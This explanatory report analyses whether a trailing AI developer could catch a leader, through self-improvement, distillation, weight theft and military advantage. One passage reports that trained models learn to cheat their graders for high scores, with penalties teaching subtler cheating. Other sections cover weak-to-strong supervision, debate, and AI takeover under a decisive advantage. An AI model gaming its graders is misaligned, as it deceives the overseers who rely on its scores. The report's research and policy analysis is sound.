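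A model that succeeds one time in 20 has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts, about the same as a single attempt by a model that succeeds half the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, but the effect is still large. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open-weight DeepSeek model repair faults in real software. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system limited to a single attempt fixed 43%.

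The successes can then become training data, so that the next version solves in one attempt problems that took the last one many. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, is the clearest example. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result. At first both are nearly random.

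Before each move, the program uses the network to search through several hundred possible continuations. The search produces a second set of probabilities, π, that is usually better than p because it takes later moves into account. The program plays against itself in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network to reduce

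error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

(The full formula also has a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large.) Reducing the first part makes the network better at predicting who will win. Reducing the second makes it immediately choose moves it previously found only by searching. The next search starts from this better network and finds even better moves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

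The search makes play much stronger at every stage. DeepMind measured the gain in the closely related AlphaGo Zero, which reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. That difference implies that the network alone would win fewer than one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. At least in a game, a weaker system that searches for longer can therefore produce excellent training data for its successor.

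Language models also need more text to learn from. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. One way past this limit is to generate problems whose answers a computer can check. Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google trained AlphaGeometry (2024) on about 100 million generated theorems and proofs, with no human solutions. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the previous best program.

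The problems have to be the right difficulty. If a model succeeds with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which roughly measures how much the model can learn from comparing its attempts. The variance is greatest when the model succeeds half the time, and about 25 times smaller when it succeeds one time in 100. A developer therefore has to make the problems harder as the model improves, and its current model can help write them.

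A follower has already used this method successfully. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The training raised its score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, close to the score of the first version of OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier.

### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment

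Many tasks have no automatic check, so a person or another model has to judge the work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model could supervise a much stronger one. They wanted to learn how people might one day supervise superhuman AI, but the result is also relevant to a developer whose best grader is weaker than the model it is training.

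They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with all its mistakes. They then trained a strong model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, which showed the best result it could be expected to reach. Their measure was

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

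If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of it.

The students usually did better than their teachers. With a training method that encouraged the strong model to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks when taught by a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers but more than 40% with teachers close to their own level. They also did better at chess when OpenAI used a chain of models, each teaching a slightly stronger one. Both chess results favour a developer whose system is only slightly weaker. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, with GPT-4 recovering only about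 10% of the gap when taught by the weakest model.

Moses Charikar and colleagues (2024) later explained some of this by showing mathematically, for a simplified setting, that the student's improvement over its teacher is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher's labels. The student gains by failing to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024) trained graders on easier mathematics problems and used them successfully on harder ones. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two strong models argue for opposing answers to questions about a text that a weaker model, the judge, couldn't read. Judges chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 48% without the debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) found that debate helped most in cases like this one, where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and had mixed results elsewhere.

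In all these studies, however, the strong model already existed. GPT-4 had learned its abilities through training that used vast amounts of text and computing power, and the weak teacher only drew them out. The experiments are good evidence that a follower can steer a model stronger than its graders, but not that it can create one without the chips to train it.

### Where these methods run into limits

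A grader's mistakes do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, 69% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right 1% of the time, only 17% are, and training on the accepted answers would mostly teach it errors. Brown and colleagues ran into this problem when they had models attempt each problem many times. Without an automatic test, they had to pick the answer by majority vote or with a model as grader, and the gains levelled off after about 100 attempts.

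The model under training may also learn to exploit the grader. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. A follower that is in a hurry and has a weaker grader could end up with a model that scores well but does poor research. The leader has the same problem and has to grade a more capable model.

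Training on model outputs without selection makes models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, each on text written by the one before. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and the later models produced increasingly repetitive text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that the damage comes mainly from discarding the original data. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if new data is added to all the earlier data. Developers both filter model-written text and mix it with human text, and either step makes it safe enough to train on.

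It is harder to say how much of AI research lacks an easy check. A developer can measure whether a change makes a small model train faster, but may have to wait for a very large training run to find out whether a new research direction was wise. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the need for verification was one of Amodei's remaining doubts about rapid progress, although Amodei thought models already carried skills over from checkable tasks to others. Mowshowitz mostly agreed and added that many large tasks break down into parts that can be checked separately. *My AI Opinions*, another Astral Codex Ten post, notes that there is also less expert work to learn from near the top of the human range, so progress there might be slower.

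These methods also use computing power to make up for a lack of skill, and the follower usually has less computing power. The weaker model in the earlier example needs ten times as many attempts for each problem it solves, because it succeeds 5% of the time and the stronger model 50%. If the follower also has a tenth of the chips, the leader solves 100 times as many problems in the same period. Repeated attempts are enough for the follower to make one particular discovery, but not to match the leader's output over a whole research programme.

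### What happens when the follower passes the threshold

The follower can still begin to automate its research once its own model is good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point at which people are less and less involved and each advance brings the next one sooner. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, argues that AI able to do more than an entry-level researcher's work could already speed up research seriously, because it is fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks. Anthropic uses a higher threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, defined as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

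The leading American companies seem to be reaching this range together. *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and that OpenAI rated its newest model as having high self-improvement capability in November. Companies have commercial reasons to say such things, but these statements came within weeks of METR's study of Anthropic. That timing fits several companies passing a gradual threshold, not one passing it alone. Chinese companies are further behind on general tests, though their lag in AI research skill may be larger or smaller than those tests suggest.

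Whether starting later is good enough depends on what the leader does in the meantime. Suppose that some level of AI would let its owner overrule everyone else, and that the leader needs additional time to turn that capability into actual power. The follower is in time if it reaches the same level before the leader has finished, that is, if

lag + follower's climb < leader's climb + leader's pause + leader's time to act

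The climb is the time from the research threshold to the decisive level, and the pause is any time the leader spends not advancing. If the leader and follower take equally long to climb, the follower is in time whenever its lag is shorter than the leader's pause and time to act combined, however long the climb is.

In the following cases, the leader's climb takes 12 months, and the follower passes the threshold six months after the leader does. Months are counted from the day the leader passes the threshold.

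| Case | Leader has acted by | Follower reaches the level in | Follower is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal climbs, leader acts in 3 months | month 15 | month 18 | 3 months late |
| Equal climbs, leader acts in 12 months | month 24 | month 18 | 6 months early |
| Equal climbs, leader pauses for 6 months and acts in 3 | month 21 | month 18 | 3 months early |
| Follower climbs half as fast, leader acts in 12 months | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months late |

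A leader might pause because it can't control its newest model. Christiano wants developers to pause before that happens and to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them from theft. A pause helps the follower only if the follower keeps going, and a follower that depends heavily on the leader's discoveries would slow down too. The balance also returns if the leader reaches a physical or technical limit below the decisive level, because the follower can then catch up. If the leader reaches the decisive level but doesn't use it, the follower has time to reach it too.

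The follower's system doesn't help if the leader acts quickly. In the earlier example of runaway growth with a six-month lag, the leader was at least five times as capable for only two and a half months. A leader that could use its advantage in that time would win, even though the follower was already automating its own research and would have caught up a few months later. Christiano's continuity argument shows at most that the follower will have a strong system, not how long it will have to use it.

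The speed of the climb matters again if the follower has fewer chips. A follower that improves half as fast falls another 12 months behind if the leader's climb takes 12 months, but only another two months behind if the climb takes two. In a very fast takeoff, the outcome therefore depends mostly on the original lag, while in a slower one the difference in computing power has time to widen the gap. Informed people still disagree about which to expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

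## Catching up by copying the leader

A follower can also skip much of the research by copying the leader's discoveries. People who accept premise 3, that rivals cannot close the gap, reply that a leader can keep its most valuable discoveries secret. The two sides disagree about what gets out of the leading company, how soon, and how much a rival can do with it.

### How progress gets out of a company

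| Channel | What the follower gets | How soon | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | A method | On publication | Chips, data, and engineers to make it work at scale |
| Staff who move | Unwritten know-how | When they start the new job | Chips and a team |
| Products | Proof that something is possible | On release | A method, and everything else |
| Open-weight models | A complete working model | On release | Chips to run it, research to improve it |
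| Distillation | Many of a released model's skills | Weeks to months | A good model to start from, chips, access to the leader's model |
| Theft of parameters | A complete model, released or not | Hours to weeks | Chips to run it, research to improve it |

Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year. Companies have since become more secretive. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the compute used, citing competition as one reason. Chinese companies publish more, so American ones can copy them too. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese developers with the world's leading research on making models efficient, including a DeepSeek method called multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory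 a model needs while it runs.

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which promising ideas failed. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* lists skills that people learn mostly from experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ones are worth running, and operating very large computing clusters. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In 2025 Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Another OpenAI researcher, Yao Shunyu, left for the Chinese company Tencent the same year. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor.

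A product can help a rival even if its maker explains nothing about it. A person familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven that the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis, and ChatGPT persuaded its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet.

Open-weight models spread fastest, but the leaders rarely publish the parameters of their best models, so open weights mostly help companies that are further behind.

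### Why distillation costs less than discovery

Distillation involves two models, a teacher that produces the outputs and a student that learns to reproduce them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In the form that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible answers. Training reduces

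error = −Σ p log q

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer, q is the student's, and the sum covers every possible answer. An outsider usually sees only the text that the teacher writes, so it collects large numbers of questions and answers and trains the student on them as it would on any other text.

Copying takes less work because the student doesn't have to repeat the teacher's failed attempts. Suppose a model learning by trial and error solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. It has to write about a million tokens to find one good solution, while a student can learn from the 10,000 tokens of that solution. At $25 per million tokens, 800,000 such solutions would cost $200,000.

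Copying probably saves a rival more computing power than it used to. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A rival that trains on the resulting models' outputs can avoid much of that computation.

When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it compared training a weaker model on R1's answers with training it by reinforcement learning. It tried both methods on the same mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba. The model scored 47% on a difficult American mathematics competition after a long run of reinforcement learning, and about 73% when trained on R1's answers instead. However, DeepSeek was copying its own model, and mathematics is a favourable case because wrong answers are easy to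 discard.

Results are worse when the student starts out weak. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the students were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of factual knowledge and coding showed little improvement. The students had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. The researchers concluded that a better starting model would help more than further imitation. A company that has trained its own strong model, as the leading Chinese companies have, can therefore get much more from distillation than a newcomer.

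### The accusations of 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms of service forbid this use.

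Coding and the use of software tools were the main targets. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and used the grades as the reward signal for its own reinforcement learning, which addressed the shortage of good graders. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic reported much larger campaigns in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company.

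| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

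According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's answers as their own, and saved the exchanges for training. Alibaba used Claude directly for research, to develop training environments and study new model designs, and Zhipu used it to judge its models' answers and filter training data. These companies were getting some of the same research help as Anthropic's own staff, although from older or weaker models. That brings the race closer to the earlier case in which shared tools speed up both developers.

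The American government supported the accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

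The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That can't be right as written, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek had responded to the earlier accusation in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, saying that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in its training data contained some. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments,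 according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

Anthropic and the American agencies both have an interest in the accusations, since Anthropic is asking for tighter export controls and a law against industrial-scale distillation. But Reuters also found evidence in Chinese sources. It reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which describe researchers using American models to generate training material and companies building software to automate the process. The practice is therefore well documented, even if outsiders can't check the counts for each company.

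### The defences of October

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that by October, new measures had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. The measures mainly protect the transcripts of Claude's reasoning, which are more useful for training than its final answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes tighter control over how reasoning data moves between accounts, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract that data, and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent offenders.

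Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, and that the company has warned that their effect may not last.

A cut of this size might still leave a rival with plenty of material. If it applied to all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave about 15 million and a 99% cut about 1.5 million. Even the smaller number is nearly twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to teach its small models, though a company trying to match a frontier model needs far more.

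### How much of the progress came from copying

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much of Chinese models' capability comes from distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without it, according to Hindustan Times. This nearly matches the earlier estimate by the Institute for Progress that distillation closes about half the gap, though both are expert judgments. According to Transformer, training on a stronger model's outputs can multiply a smaller company's compute severalfold.

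Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and their outputs measurably resemble those of American models. This suggests that their developers trained them on American models' outputs, deliberately or not, but it doesn't show how much that training improved them.

ByteDance is the closest thing to an experiment. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other developers' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This is consistent with a large benefit from distillation, but one company's experience isn't enough to measure it. Anthropic's defences may provide better evidence. If they work, and if distillation matters as much as Khan thinks, the measured lag should grow over the next few generations of Chinese models. But tighter limits on renting chips took effect in the same autumn, so it will be hard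 to separate the two causes.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts a larger change, arguing that the United States might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation. The earlier formula for compute gives a similar lag, about 19 months, if China loses access to American chips and effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At the faster rate of 144-fold a year, the lag would be about nine months.

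Anthropic also disputes that clever algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. It argues that developing better algorithms requires chips for experiments, and that each improvement is worth more to a company with more chips. On this view, a follower without access to American chips or the outputs of American models would discover less and copy less.

### Where copying stops

In distillation, the student's error is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%. A student that does the same has an error of 0.33. A better student, which gives the right answer 99%, has an error of 0.47, so further training to match this teacher would make it worse.

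A follower can slightly outperform its teacher by discarding wrong answers before training or by combining the strengths of several teachers. The weak-to-strong experiments described earlier also produced students that outperformed their teachers. But these gains depend on checking answers well or on the student already having unused ability. DeepSeek's R1 paper similarly concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

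The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang's reason for ByteDance's ban: distillation would at best keep closing the gap, and it would be hard to truly surpass the leader that way. Another reported motive, according to AI Under Heaven, was to avoid angering the White House. Liang had also worried about relying on imitation. In July 2024, he said that unless China learned to originate as well as imitate, it would "forever be a follower".

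Hindustan Times compares a distiller to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison holds only for a company that does nothing but copy. A follower can distil a model slightly weaker than the leader's, at a fraction of the cost, and then train it further with its own research. The distilled model is already the slightly weaker system that the main objection to premise 3 requires. To go further, the follower still needs chips and research infrastructure. Researchers at Chinese companies worry that firms which rely on distillation will not have built that infrastructure when AI systems start to design their successors.

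### Whether secrecy lengthens a lead

Rivals can't distil a model they can't use. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. Rivals also can't query the unreleased models that speed up Anthropic's own research.

If a follower relies entirely on distillation, its lag behind the leader's best internal model is at least

lag = time before release + time to copy

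Suppose a follower needs four months to copy a model once it is released. If the leader first keeps the model private for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the follower is about five and a half months behind. If the leader keeps it private for six months, the follower is ten months behind. An outsider who compares only released models would see a four-month lag in both cases.

It is harder to keep a rival from copying a model's abilities if another company sells something similar. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to another American company's best model. It used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The resulting model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks on Chrome, even though Zhipu had never had access to Mythos Preview.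 One company's secrecy therefore protects only the abilities that no competitor offers, and two American companies with roughly equal models would both have to withhold them to prevent copying.

Companies can also keep their methods secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That suggests Anthropic had a lead in methods over some competitors, but not necessarily over OpenAI, which may have found the same methods and also kept them secret. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival who read it might not have known which part to copy.

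Secret methods are harder to contain than secret models, because the staff who use them can leave. A leader that withholds its best model also gives up sales that could pay for chips, while a rival that releases a slightly weaker one earns that money instead. Secrecy may also push followers to stop relying on the leader's outputs. ByteDance can afford to offer inferior models for a while because it has other income, and China would be harder to slow down later if it no longer depended on the outputs of American models.

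Secrecy probably lengthens leads, especially over followers that depend heavily on distillation. It slows a follower much less if that follower can hire the leader's staff and has the chips to repeat the leader's experiments. The leading American companies fit that description better than the Chinese ones.

### Theft of a model's parameters

A thief could get the leader's best model, even if the company had never released it, by copying the files that hold its parameters. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit a second could transfer in a little over six hours. Companies can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the parameters. At one megabyte a second, the same transfer would take 32 days, which would give the company a better chance of noticing it.

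Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. Its security standard at the time was meant to stop criminal groups and most other private attackers, but not the most sophisticated operations by states. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 kinds of attack, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown flaws in software, and defined five levels of security. The highest would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. They judged that this level was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from governments to reach it.

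In the best-known thefts and leaks made public up to early 2026, nobody obtained a rival's current frontier model. In 2023 someone posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. The French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked an old model. According to the *New York Times*, a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from messages on an internal forum in early 2023 but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. The files he took described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres.

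Stealing the leader's model would cut a rival's lag to almost nothing on the day the rival got it running. Any leading Chinese company has the skill to run a stolen model and train it further, and enough chips to run some copies. But a leader with 16 times as many chips could run 16 times as many copies, and the thief couldn't learn from the parameters alone how the leader trained the model or what it plans to try next. If the leader's capability then rises by 12 units a year and the thief's by 8, the thief is four months behind again after a year and has to steal another model to catch up.

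Whether a rival that steals the leader's model can catch up in time depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the rival steals the model on the day the leader's AI becomes able to automate research, but then improves it half as fast as the leader does because it has fewer chips. Suppose also that the leader needs three months to turn decisive capability into power over others. If the leader takes 12 months to reach decisive capability, it has acted by month 15, and the rival reaches the same level in month 24. If the leader takes two months, it has acted by month 5, but the rival reaches that level in month 4. The leader's security therefore matters more when AI improves quickly, because the rival's shortage of chips may not delay it long enough.

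## How large a gap would let the leader overrule everyone else

The timing comparisons so far have assumed Premise 4, which says that some level of AI is decisive, meaning that its owner can overrule everyone else unless a rival reaches the same level in time. Supporters of this premise argue that better AI could give its owner power over others by military or economic means. The closest thing to a historical test is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

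### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is large enough depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that could have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a dominant power has to be safe from present and future attacks.

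In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project gets far enough ahead depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI rises from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before a second one starts. If the rise takes decades, several projects will go through it side by side, and none will get far enough ahead. A takeoff of intermediate length could go either way. Bostrom gives the example of a takeoff that lasts a year and a leader that is six months ahead. In each project, people do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, and the AI does most of it for the last three. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the follower enters the last stage.

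A six-month lead is not unusual. Bostrom compared six Cold War technologies and found that the second superpower trailed the first by anywhere from one month (human spaceflight) to five years (missiles with several independently aimed warheads).

In his example, the leader has a much better system for several months, but that may not be enough for it to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at all intellectual work.) They suggest that a leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. A six-month lead would amount to 15 levels only if the leader had gained two and a half levels a month.

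Bostrom also considered why a leader might not use a decisive advantage. Governments rarely risk all their territory for a small chance of gaining much more. Officials may have moral objections or doubt that the plan would work. Conspirators have reason to distrust one another, because if 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25. Conquest also takes lives and money. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of his chapter, explains that he expected these restraints to be weaker for an AI acting on its own behalf. A very large technological lead would weaken the last restraint for people too, since a country that could disarm all others without killing anyone would lose little by doing so.

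In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger Govind Pimpale says an actor has a decisive advantage only if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own and could plausibly be willing to do so. A disease that killed 99% of humanity might therefore be a decisive weapon for a terrorist group but not for a democracy.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's military case in *Situational Awareness* starts from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in troops or tanks. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to the coalition's 20- to 30-year lead in sensors, guided weapons, stealth and other military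 technology.

He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead was. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument also converted a short lead into a longer period of progress at the normal rate, and the same limit applies. A six-month lead, roughly what American companies have over Chinese ones, would be long enough only if progress were at least 40 times faster than normal.

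The comparison probably gives technology too much credit. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's weapons did so much damage because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. Better weapons and better soldiers multiplied each other's effect. A skilled opponent with the same outdated equipment would have lost fewer tanks.

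The coalition's victory also fell well short of domination, because it drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 American and British forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years fighting an insurgency. Aschenbrenner expects robots to police whole populations, which would make occupation much easier, but the leader would then have to build the robots as well as win the war. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, while the countries an AI leader would most need to overrule have them.

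### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb any attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. According to Pimpale, this works only if the country's leaders are able and willing to order the strike, enough weapons survive to carry it out, and the damage matters to the attacker. A decisive advantage has to remove at least one of these conditions, for example by killing the leadership, destroying the weapons or intercepting them in flight.

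Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel as evidence that missile defence already works, because the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. But the other 1% is about three missiles, which could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads.

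A disarming attack therefore has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a country has 300 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a 99.965% chance against each one. If the chance stayed at 99% but missile defence stopped 90% of the warheads launched in reply, the chance that none got through would rise from 5% to 74%.

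*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

required value of victory = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy completely, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attack. If D is 100 and I is 1, victory has to be worth 1,920 to justify a strike when π is 5%, but only 36 when π is 74% and 2 when π is 99%. AI that made a disarming strike more reliable would make striking much more tempting, even if some risk remained. But for the AGI race itself, the paper simply assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate, which is the point in dispute.

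Submarines are the main reason to doubt that assumption. Radio waves and light fade quickly in seawater, so a navy has to search a huge area mostly by sound, and smarter AI can't change how far a faint sound carries. One missed submarine can destroy many cities. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear forces depend on old, simple and widely dispersed technology, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that deterrence will probably survive AI, though they described ways it might not.

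A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most warheads then sit in known places such as silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, and only a handful of submarines are at sea. The attacker would only need to find those submarines and hit the rest of the warheads before anyone could launch. But a country that feared such an attack could send more submarines to sea, move its launchers around, or prepare to fire on warning. It could also use its own AI to design decoys and find weak points in its forces. A rival with slightly weaker AI is therefore much harder to defeat than the present-day militaries Aschenbrenner describes.

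The attacker would also have to trust a plan that it could never rehearse. Pimpale acknowledges that a new weapon may fail in the field. In the formula, a leader that wrongly believes π is 99% suffers the full damage of retaliation.

### The time needed to build weapons

Many of the weapons Aschenbrenner describes are physical, so someone has to test, manufacture and deploy them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view, based on earlier general-purpose technologies, that AI advances are unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

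Hardware delays also limit the follower. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If the leader found a way to track submarines, a follower on that schedule could not replace its own in time. Hardware delays protect the follower only until the leader has built its own weapons.

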